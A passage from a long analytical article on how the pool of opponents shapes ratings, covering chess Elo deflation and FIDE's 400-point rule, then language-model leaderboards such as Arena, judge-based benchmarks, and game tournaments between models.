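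Serbian players, who often meet visitors from abroad, provide a rough check on Milvang's example. They performed 8 points below their ratings against Germans and 101 below against Indians. This suggests that Indian players were underrated by about 93 points relative to Germans, less than a third of the 303-point gap between the two averages after the reform. Most of that gap may therefore reflect a real difference in playing strength.

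To explain the national differences, the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon points to the cost of submitting tournaments to FIDE, which leaves players in poorer countries with fewer rated games. Ghita thinks the number of active young players matters more. Both explanations fit the mechanism described above, in which ratings lag behind skill and few games against outside players correct them.

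In a nearly closed pool of players, a rating can become almost unrelated to a player's strength outside it. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* describes Claude Bloodgood, who organised officially rated tournaments in prison while serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia. He played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over five years. His rating rose from 1873 in the late 1970s to 2712 by the end of 1996, one of the highest in the United States and enough to qualify for the national championship.

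Grinberg took the game counts from federation records. He also knew outside players who had faced Bloodgood in prison, and they thought his strength was closer to 1700. Grinberg considers it likely that Bloodgood manipulated the system, but Bloodgood denied wrongdoing and blamed how the federation ran its ratings. The federation did not invite him to the championship. Even if every game was honest, the results showed mainly that Bloodgood was much stronger than the other prisoners. His national rating depended on their ratings, and very few games tested whether those ratings were accurate.

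### Choosing much weaker opponents

Players can also raise their ratings by choosing whom to play. Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a rating gap of more than 400 points counts as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92 percent. Elite players, whose K-factor is 10, therefore gained at least 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

At a gap of 1,000 points, the Elo formula gives the favourite an expected score of 99.7 percent, which would make a win worth 0.03 points. Under the rule, a player who scored 99.7 percent in such games would gain about 77 points per 100 games. Normally, a rising rating raises the expected score until the gains stop, but the rule prevents this. The table shows what each result is worth to an elite player at this gap. Without the rule, a win would earn nothing, because FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 100 percent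 for gaps above 735 points.

| Result against a player rated 1,000 points lower | With the 400-point rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.8 | 0 |
| Draw | −4.2 | −5 |
| Loss | −9.2 | −10 |

In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, gained 9 points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that he was playing in small American tournaments to complete the 40 games he needed to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. From 1 October, FIDE stopped applying the 400-point rule to players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that Nakamura had triggered the change but that at least five other players had also been exploiting the rule.

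The new calculation errs in the opposite direction, by setting the stronger player's expected score too high. In Friedel (2025), *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Sonas reports that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5 percent in 199 games against opponents below 2000. At that rate, a grandmaster would score 12.5 points in 13 games. The expected score was about 12 under the old rule, so the grandmaster would gain about 5 rating points. It is 13 under the new one, so the grandmaster would lose 5. A player just below 2650, still under the old rule, would therefore gain points from the same results that would lower the rating of a player just above it. Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points would fit the data better.

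Deflation had also changed the effect of the old rule. In games with gaps of at least 412 points, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored more than 95 percent in 2010 and 2011 but 92.1 percent in 2022 and 2023. By then, the 92 percent cap was close to the group's average score and mainly favoured the very strongest players.

Macieja made a similar criticism, quoted by TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. He argued that the Elo formula underestimates weak players when the rating gap is very large, so top players should now expect to lose points against them. He also complained that this was the fourth version of the rule in four years and that FIDE had published no analysis of its likely effects. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations but thought them unnecessary.

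Another grandmaster, David Howell, warned that the change would hurt professionals who depend on open tournaments, and proposed a minimum average opponent rating for Candidates qualification instead. FIDE has since removed the incentive by dropping the rating place from the 2028 tournament, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026).

### When everyone improves together

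Elo ratings stay stable as long as each player's expected gains and losses cancel out. Ben-Moshe and Genesove show that ratings don't drift even when everyone improves, provided the expected score for every pair stays the same. When an underrated newcomer joins, the newcomer's opponents score less than predicted and their ratings fall.

In both cases, a given rating comes to represent more skill. Draws can help distinguish between the two cases, because stronger players draw more often. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic, the share of draws rose from 29.1 to 33.7 percent. A loss of points alone would not make the same two people draw more often, so the players had probably changed. The timing fits the release of stronger chess engines, but the data do not show who used them, and other changes in habits during the pandemic could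 also have contributed.

To measure the shift, they matched each new rating to the old rating with the same pattern of draws. A rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponded to 2144 before it, and 1700 corresponded to 1906. This conversion explained more than 90 percent of the change in wins and draws. The shift was larger at lower ratings, so adding the same number to every rating could not have corrected it. FIDE's reform did add more points at lower ratings, but only 120 at 1700 and none at 2000.

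### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A fixed version of a language model does not change, so the main cause of rating deflation in chess is absent. Evaluators can also run an old model against new opponents as long as it remains available, which is not possible with the chess players of 1971. A Bradley-Terry fit to all games uses no initial ratings, so a newcomer cannot take points from others by starting with a rating that is too low.

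Evaluators who update Elo ratings game by game can still have the same problem. Suppose 18 models average 1500, and a new model also starts at 1500 although its true strength is 200 points above their average. If all K values are equal, the 18 older models will lose about 10 points each on average before the ratings settle.

The pool around an unchanged model also keeps improving, so the model's rating falls if organisers hold the average rating constant. Organisers can correct this by fixing one model's rating as an anchor, because the drop is the same for every model.

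Changes in the gaps between models are harder to correct. In chess, the gaps between players' ratings can change even when results are additive, because ratings lag behind changing skill and some players meet more underrated opponents than others. Neither cause applies to fixed models rated with a Bradley-Terry fit, so only non-additive results can change their gaps beyond chance. Chess data therefore cannot show how much the choice of opponents changes the gaps between language models.

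## Reanalyses of language-model leaderboards

Votes on language models give more direct evidence. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users choose between two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes the ratings.

On language-model leaderboards, unlike in a game, neither model sees the other's answer, so neither can react to it, and a third party picks the winner. If the choice of opponents changes the rankings by more than chance would, the cause must be the judging or the prompts.

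Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of the prompts concern code, a third history and a third poetry. The judge ranks three models in the order A, B, C on code, B, C, A on history, and C, A, B on poetry. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. Strong cycles like this are less likely in practice, because a model that is good at one kind of prompt tends to be good at others.

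Early critics of these leaderboards, such as Boubdir and colleagues, focused on the Elo update, which Chatbot Arena used before switching to Bradley-Terry. Daynauth and colleagues then compared rating methods on Arena votes. They took every set of three models in which the first won most votes against the second, and the second won most votes against the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept this order in 77 percent of cases and the Elo ranking in 68 percent.

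### Changing the baseline in tests with an AI judge

Some leaderboards use a language model as the judge and compare every entrant with the same opponent, called the baseline. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by how often the judge prefers their answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. If results were additive, every baseline would produce the same ranking, apart from chance variation.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Only 20 percent of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61 percent of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

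Some of this reordering may be due to chance. In the example that Xu and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4 Turbo when the baseline is Llama 3 70B, with win rates of 68 and 67 percent, but below it when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus, with win rates of 68 and 72 percent. The test has 805 prompts, so each win rate could have a standard error of more than one percentage point. GPT-4 Turbo's larger lead against Claude is harder to attribute to chance.

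The researchers measured non-transitivity directly by taking three models at a time and examining the judge's preferences on each prompt. Their first measure, shown in the table, is the share of prompts on which these preferences break transitivity, for example by forming a cycle. This measure counts narrow and wide violations equally, so the researchers based a second one on the judge's probabilities. They predicted each pair's result from the other two pairs, assuming additivity, and averaged the differences between predicted and actual results.

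| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three clearly different in strength | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| The two weaker ones close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| The two stronger ones close | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles not much less often than a judge that flipped a coin for each pair would. Such a judge would produce a cycle on 25 percent of prompts, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

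Much of the problem is related to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Swapping the order changed at least one preference on more than 96 percent of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, and on 56 to 73 percent with GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the models.

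The published counts imply that 178 of GPT-4 Turbo's 180 violations occurred on those order-sensitive prompts. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning is a second cause, since violations also occur when order makes no difference, but these four comparisons include only two such cases. Position bias did not necessarily cause the other 178, because order matters most when two answers are about equally good, and close calls can produce cycles without any bias. Averaging both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 percent.

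When the researchers averaged each pair's results over all prompts, the violations mostly cancelled out, and no three models formed a cycle. The averages were still not quite additive. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, so additivity would give them equal win rates against Claude 3 Opus. Their win rates were 72 and 68 percent, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other in a round-robin, ranked them with a Bradley-Terry model, and checked the ranking against the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The reported correlations imply that the round-robin ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Arena, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's single baseline. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. Without it, they were 30 and 35, so correcting for length reduced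 the number of differences about four times as much as changing the opponents did.

A round-robin also requires more comparisons, because each new model has to be compared with every existing one. The researchers got nearly the same agreement with Arena by matching each new model with opponents close to its current rating, which takes about five comparisons in a pool of 20. Clones can shift the result under either method.

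### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes (about 0.003 percent) was enough.

The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the rating gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings. The refit confirms any ranking change the method reports, but the method can miss other changes.

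The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In the two votes, the second-placed version lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Losing to a much weaker model lowers a model's score more than losing to an equal, and removing these two votes moved the second-placed version into first.

This result shows that the leaders were nearly equal, and a different sample of voters could just as easily have reversed their order. It is not evidence that the choice of opponents affected the ranking, because the pool of models stayed the same and the pairing schedule barely changed.

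The result also describes a worst case, since the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that changing 30 random votes in the same dataset hardly affected the overall ranking. Even reversing 30 votes chosen for maximum damage changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. With their own search method, they had to remove five votes to change the top model, while Huang and colleagues had to remove two.

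A ranking is harder to change when the change must be statistically clear. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove two votes to swap the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, but 19 to swap them so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

Huang and colleagues also changed the top team in a basketball dataset by removing 17 of 109,892 games. The most robust ranking they tested came from human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top model. They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert judges and more carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which makes a wide gap at the top more likely.

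### Sampling, private variants and retired models

Other critics have focused on how Arena chooses which models to compare. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models, and concluded that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

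Their first complaint was about sampling rates. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of the comparisons, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

Uneven sampling biases ratings only if results are not additive, in which case results against a few popular models count for more in every model's rating. Singh and colleagues were more concerned about access to data, because companies whose models appear more often also collect more user prompts, which they can use for training.

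The second complaint was that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck. The paper gives two different figures for the gain in its simulation: about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and about 50 points from testing 20.

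Arena objected that these figures depend mainly on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good entries would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 to 12 points, too high on average.

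If the variants really differ, the gain can be larger and will not disappear with more votes. Arena considers it a benefit that companies can identify their best model this way. Singh and colleagues argue that the practice rewards companies for fitting their models to Arena's particular voters and prompts, especially if some competitors do not know that they can do the same. Arena says the policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone.

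Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by secretly entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. Since the copies were identical, the difference must be noise. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

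Private variants could also affect other models' ratings. If Arena counted votes on them, Meta's 27 variants might have acted as near clones in the pool of opponents. Outsiders cannot check this because Arena leaves private comparisons out of the data it releases.

The third complaint, about retired models, is the most relevant to the choice of opponents. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without announcing it, while it officially listed 47 as retired. This matters because the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, so a model that retired early has a record based mostly on English prompts.

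The researchers simulated a model's retirement using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first type, but only 20 percent on the second. The tasks gradually shifted from the first type to the second. When D retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted, and B never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The final order differed from the order when all four models stayed. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it does so on Arena, because the researchers chose the win rates.

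A second simulation, with seven models, restricted which pairs could meet and also produced a wrong ranking. Because the simulated results were additive, the errors must have come from having too few votes, or none, between some groups of models.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

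### Separating noise from the effect of opponents

More votes would probably settle the order of the two GPT-4 Turbo versions and shrink the gap between the identical copies of Aya Vision, but they would not remove any effect of which opponents each model faced.

Many experiments change both the opponents and the number of votes. For example, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one influential model and all its votes, 6.2 percent of the total, from the Chatbot Arena dataset. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. The remaining models had lost both an opponent and some of their votes. Removing the same number of votes at random would show how much of the change in rankings came from the smaller sample.

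*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three models in an early set of Arena votes whose results form a cycle, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. When there are few votes per pair, a cycle can appear by chance even if the true win rates are transitive.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separated the two more cleanly, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, it compared the log-odds from their head-to-head votes with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If results are additive, these should match on average.

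Head-to-head votes between unrelated models matched the predictions from their results against other models, but votes between related models were more one-sided than predicted. The log-odds were about 28 percent larger than predicted for versions of the same model, 23 percent larger for different sizes of one generation, and 10 percent larger for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models predicted 60.3 percent.

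One possible reason is that related models share many strengths and weaknesses. These cancel out when the two are compared, so even a small overall advantage decides more of the votes. Bakshi and colleagues found a stronger effect for models whose answers had similar wording, but they could not establish the cause.

The larger Llama leads the smaller one by 105 Elo points in their head-to-head votes and by 73 points in their results against other models. The published gap therefore depends partly on how often the two are paired. The effect widens the gap between related models without reversing their order, but an unrelated model rated between them could swap ranks with one of them.

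The effect on the leaderboard as a whole was small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, no model moved by more than 8 points or 3 places, because about 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models. The effect could be larger in a pool made up mostly of one company's models.

The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the Arena data, estimating the win rate between two related models from about 260 direct votes gave a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimating it from votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were used.

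## Game tournaments between language models

Models in a game can react to each other, so one can win by exploiting an opponent's habits, but the same strategy may not work against other opponents. Game rankings are therefore more likely than Arena rankings to depend on which models took part.

### Cycles at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, predicted that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. They argued that games have few ways to play almost perfectly or as badly as possible, but many ways to be average. Average players can have different weaknesses, so each may do well against different opponents. A plot with skill as its height and the amount of cyclic behaviour at each skill level as its width resembles a spinning top.

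To test the idea, the researchers built large sets of artificial players for games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Hex and Go on small boards, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. They also used agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. They worked out how the players in each set did against each other, then sorted the players into layers. The top layer held the players in an equilibrium, meaning a mix of players that no other player in the set can beat on average. They then removed that layer and repeated the process with the remaining players. The middle layers tended to contain the most players and the most three-player cycles.

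If the same holds for language models, the choice of opponents matters most in games that the models play moderately well. But search programs that differ mainly in how far they look ahead may poorly represent the variety of styles among language models.

### How one weak player affected the poker results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a tournament of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with ten models. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in total. To cancel out much of the luck, they dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time.

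The setup encouraged models to adapt to their opponents. During a 100-hand match, each model could read the full record of earlier hands, including cards the opponent had folded. The prompt's instructions were to play in a theoretically sound way by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

The organisers ranked the models by their average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. GPT-5 mini came last by far, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Because players win only what others lose, the other nine models won 10.5 on average. Without GPT-5 mini, they would have played only each other and averaged zero. Gemini 3 Flash won 5.5, which was below the average of the nine.

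Whether the order would also change depends on how much each model won from GPT-5 mini. The published results give the share of matches won in each pairing but not the winnings, so the table below shows the order under two assumptions. The first is that all nine models won the same amount from GPT-5 mini. The second is that the two Gemini models broke even against it and the other seven each won 122 big blinds per 100 hands. The match results fit the second assumption better, because GPT-5 mini won 55 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, but lost clearly to the other seven.

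| Big blinds won per 100 hands | All ten models | Without GPT-5 mini, if all nine won equally from it | Without GPT-5 mini, if the Gemini models broke even against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | +40.5 | +37.1 |
| o3 | +29.7 | +21.5 | +18.2 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | +18.6 | +15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | +8.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | +2.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | −5.7 | +6.2 |
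| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −23.2 | −26.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −28.9 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −33.4 | −36.8 |

If all nine models won the same amount of money from GPT-5 mini, removing it would leave their order unchanged. If the Gemini models instead broke even against it, Gemini 3 Flash would overtake both Claude models, and Gemini 3 Pro would overtake DeepSeek V3.2. The true figures could differ from both columns, because a model can win most of its matches and still lose money overall if its few losses are large.

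The published error bars do not account for this kind of change. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 to 24, and both recalculated figures fall outside it.

First place is more secure. GPT-5.2 won between 57 and 76 percent of its matches against every opponent. o3 would take first place only if GPT-5.2 had beaten GPT-5 mini by at least 152 big blinds per 100 hands more than o3 did.

Grok 4's third place is less secure. It won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It beat one of them, GPT-5 mini, in 90 percent of matches, the most one-sided result of the tournament. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 owed its high winnings to large margins in favourable pairings. Removing GPT-5 mini from the pool would put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Grok 4 if Grok 4 won at least 85 big blinds per 100 hands more from GPT-5 mini than Opus did.

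Playing styles may explain why the weakest model, GPT-5 mini, beat the two stronger Gemini models. GPT-5 mini raised on 98 percent of the hands in which it acted first. Gemini Pro folded to such raises 44 percent of the time and Gemini Flash 34 percent, while no other model folded more than 24 percent of the time. Constant raising wins many small pots from players who fold often, but it loses large ones to players who call with better cards. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by making one of the Gemini models fold less.

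The later ten-game version of Game Arena counts each poker match as a win or a loss, so a very weak player can no longer inflate an opponent's score by losing huge sums. A weak player can still affect the ranking if some models beat it more reliably than expected from their results against other models.

### Chess and Werewolf

The chess results are more orderly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated 11 models, from 0 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the gaps between models are so large that the choice of opponents would have to change the ratings a lot to change the order.

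The models all preferred the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the ranking might have reflected how well each model knew that opening. To check, the organisers ran another tournament that started each game from one of 20 popular opening positions. Only the top two models swapped places, and they had been just 28 points apart.

Weak models often tried illegal moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five extra attempts per game to find legal ones. This weakness hurts a model against any opponent, which fits the idea that there are few cycles at the bottom of the skill range.

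Small samples can produce cycles by chance, as with the early Arena votes. In the Werewolf tournament of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the pairwise results over all 31,472 games contained no cycle, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average.

The choice of game affected the rankings more than the choice of openings did. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and eighth out of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth in chess and first in poker.

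### Head-to-head results within each game

If results within a game are additive, two models' ratings in that game should predict their results against each other. Plomecka and colleagues published the complete record between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose this pair because the models had similar overall ratings but different strengths. For each game, the table compares Opus 5's actual score with the score predicted from the two models' ratings in that game. A draw counts as half a win.

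| Game | Games played | Predicted score for Opus 5 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 84% | 100% |
| Four in a Row | 10 | 87% | 80% |
| Dots and Boxes | 36 | 69% | 78% |
| Lines of Action | 18 | 85% | 81% |
| Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves | 40 | 50% | 63% |
| Coin Game, a team game about coordination | 40 | 49% | 50% |
| Chess | 8 | 7% | 0% |
| Poker | 200 | 44% | 41% |
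| Bargaining | 22 | 41% | 36% |

The ratings predict 189.2 points for Opus 5 over the 378 games, and it scored 189.5. Chance could explain the difference between the predicted and actual scores in each type of game. The largest difference relative to sampling error was in Dark Hex, at about 1.6 standard errors.

This is evidence against a strong opponent effect within individual games, even for two models with contrasting strengths. But it covers only one of 741 pairs, and most of the samples are small. In Lines of Action, for example, 18 games are too few to reliably detect a 15-point difference between Opus 5's true win rate and the predicted one.

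The overall ratings, which combine all ten games, do much worse. They predict that Opus 5 scores 54 percent in every game, while its actual score ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Other models' results are even more uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking and came first in six of the nine games it played, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

Combining games can therefore make results non-additive even if the results within each game are additive. It has the same effect as combining different kinds of prompts on Arena.

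### Twenty-two social games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games that involve cooperation, negotiation, bluffing or hidden roles. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o. They played 4,588 games in total, and the paper fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to results from the 18 games it classed as competitive.

He and colleagues designed the schedule to give every model a balanced set of opponents. In two-player and two-team games, each pair of models met six times per game. In team games, one model filled all the seats on its team, and each model played each side equally often. In most games where players compete individually, all pairs played in the same match about equally often. No model played against itself.

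A balanced schedule prevents a model from ranking higher just because it met weaker opponents, but the ranking still depends on which ten models took part.

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants carry bags past a sheriff, who can inspect them or accept a bribe. As sheriff, it inspected 84 percent of the bags that came with a bribe. This worked well because 85 percent of such bags contained contraband. Eight of its nine opponents put contraband in 62 to 98 percent of all their bags. Inspecting so often might have worked less well against more honest merchants, or ones who offered bribes for legal goods.

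Qwen3-1.7B also came first in Insider. In this game, players ask questions to find a secret word and then vote on which of them knew it from the start. If nobody finds the word, everyone loses. Qwen3-1.7B's teams asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word, which revealed its role. These teams caught the insider in 76 percent of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's teams asked better questions but caught the insider only 26 percent of the time. An insider that hid its knowledge better while still helping the group could have removed Qwen3-1.7B's advantage.

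Each model played only 54 games of Sheriff and 54 of Insider, so the exact order in either game is uncertain. Combining results from games of the same type gives firmer evidence that rankings differ. In the four bluffing games, the ratings clearly separated 27 pairs of models, and six of those pairs were in the opposite order from the overall ranking. In the four matrix games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the 26 clearly separated pairs were reversed.

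The overall ranking depended much less on how the researchers combined the games. Averaging the five families of games with equal weight produced a ranking that correlated at 0.96 with the original. Ratings from the six hidden-role games alone put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as ratings from all 18 games did, partly because hidden-role games made up 43 percent of the competitive games played.

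This stability may not extend to other pools of models. The ten models differed greatly in general ability, and a much stronger model will usually rank higher whichever opponents it meets. Opponents with different styles but similar strength would be a harder test of whether rankings stay stable. Combining results from different games can also hide opposite effects. If a group of opponents raises a model's rating by 50 points in bluffing games and lowers it by 50 points in negotiation games, its overall rating may barely change.

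### Adding 16 models to Game Arena

Between the first release of the ten-game leaderboard and November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues added 16 models to the original 23. Of the available evidence, this expansion comes closest to an experiment on the opponent pool, because they left 15 of the original models unchanged and kept most of those models' earlier games against each other. The other eight replayed their games with a new harness, the software that describes the game to a model and reads its moves.

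The 15 unchanged models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Only two of their 105 pairs swapped. GPT-5.6 Sol fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 fell behind o3.

The new harness, which connects a model to the games, affected rankings much more than the arrival of 16 new opponents did. The eight models that received it gained between 21 and 101 points, with an average of 66. Of the 148 original pairs that included at least one of these models, 32 (22 percent) changed order, compared with 2 percent of the pairs in which neither model received it.

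Ratings moved more than ranks. The ratings of the 15 unchanged models shifted by an average of 9.6 points, up or down. Judging by the published error bars, sampling error would cause a shift of only about 4 points, even if the two sets of ratings had no games in common.

GPT-5.5 fell 27 points, the largest of these shifts. The 95 percent intervals for its old and new ratings do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its own harness did not change, but 24 of its 38 opponents were either new or had the new harness.

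GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5 shrank from 64 points to 35, although neither model had changed. If the results were additive, GPT-5.5 would have kept the same lead over every other unchanged model. The published figures do not separate the effect of adding new models from the effect of improving old ones.

Missing games may also have contributed. The three strongest newcomers, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, had no poker results, and poker was one of GPT-5.5's better games. GPT-5.5 might have beaten them at poker, but the overall rating includes no poker games between them.

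Among the unchanged models, those at the top mostly lost points and those at the bottom mostly gained them. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the highest and lowest rated of these models, shrank from 248 points to 202. A straight line fitted to all 15 ratings implies that gaps shrank by about 14 percent. Sampling error alone would shrink them by less than 1 percent.

### How the scheduler chooses games

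Game Arena's scheduler works on one game at a time. It regularly fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and calculates, for each pair of models, how confident it can be about which one is better. The confidence is

q = Φ(|d| / s),

where d is the gap between the two ratings, s is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A q of 0.5 means that the results give no indication of the order, and a q of 1 means near certainty.

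A pair keeps its full allotment of games if q is 0.95 or lower. Above that, the scheduler multiplies the allotment by 1 − x³, where x rises from 0 at a q of 0.95 to 1 at a q of 1. The pair keeps 78 percent of its games at a q of 0.98, 49 percent at 0.99 and none at 1. If later results make the order less certain, the scheduler requests more games.

The scheduler's confidence about which model in a pair is better depends on their results against shared opponents as well as their games against each other. If A regularly beats C and C regularly beats B, the scheduler can rate A as almost certainly better than B after very few games between them. This saves money when results are close to additive. But if B has a strategy that works against A in particular, the scheduler may stop pairing them before this becomes clear. In a safety test, it could therefore miss an important finding, such as an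 otherwise weak attacker that reliably defeats one strong defender.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler in simulated tournaments of 10 to 50 models. When its confidence in the order of a pair was above 95 percent, that order was correct 99.87 percent of the time. However, the simulated results came from a Bradley-Terry model, so no model could have a special advantage against a particular opponent.

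Replaying real chess games is a better test. The researchers took a complete round-robin of 6,120 games that 18 models had already played, and let the scheduler choose which games to use. They repeated this 200 times with the games in different orders. On average, the scheduler used 1,462 games, and pairs of models rated more than 400 points apart met only 2.4 times.

Concentrating the chess games on close pairs produced a ranking that agreed with the complete tournament on 98.9 percent of pairs, compared with 97.9 percent when the same number of games was spread evenly. Every pair that the scheduler stopped early ended up in the right order. The ratings were slightly less accurate than with the even schedule, with a typical error of 36 points instead of 34.

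### Why an uneven schedule matters more across games

The schedule has a larger effect on the overall ratings, because two models can be closely matched at one game and far apart at another. Suppose model M is 400 points stronger than model N at checkers, and the two are equal at poker. If they play 40 games of each, M should score about 56.4 points out of 80, an overall lead of 151 rating points. If the scheduler stops their checkers games after two, M should score about 21.8 out of 42, a lead of only 13 rating points. M is as strong as before, but 40 of the 42 games are now poker.

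The overall leaderboard gives each game the same total weight, so poker does not count more than checkers. But within a single game such as checkers, pairs of models that played each other more often still count for more.

Plomecka and colleagues found this effect when they simulated adding each of the 39 models to the leaderboard as if it were new. They drew the results from the models' ratings in the individual games and let the scheduler choose the pairings. The simulation placed the top three models 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings and GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, 22 points above its own. On average, the simulated rating was about 0.76 times the actual rating plus 44 points, so models moved towards the middle of the pool.

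The researchers attribute the shift to how the schedule divided games between close and lopsided pairings. Random variation did not cause it. When they replaced the simulated wins and losses with their expected values, no model's final rating changed by more than 2.5 points.

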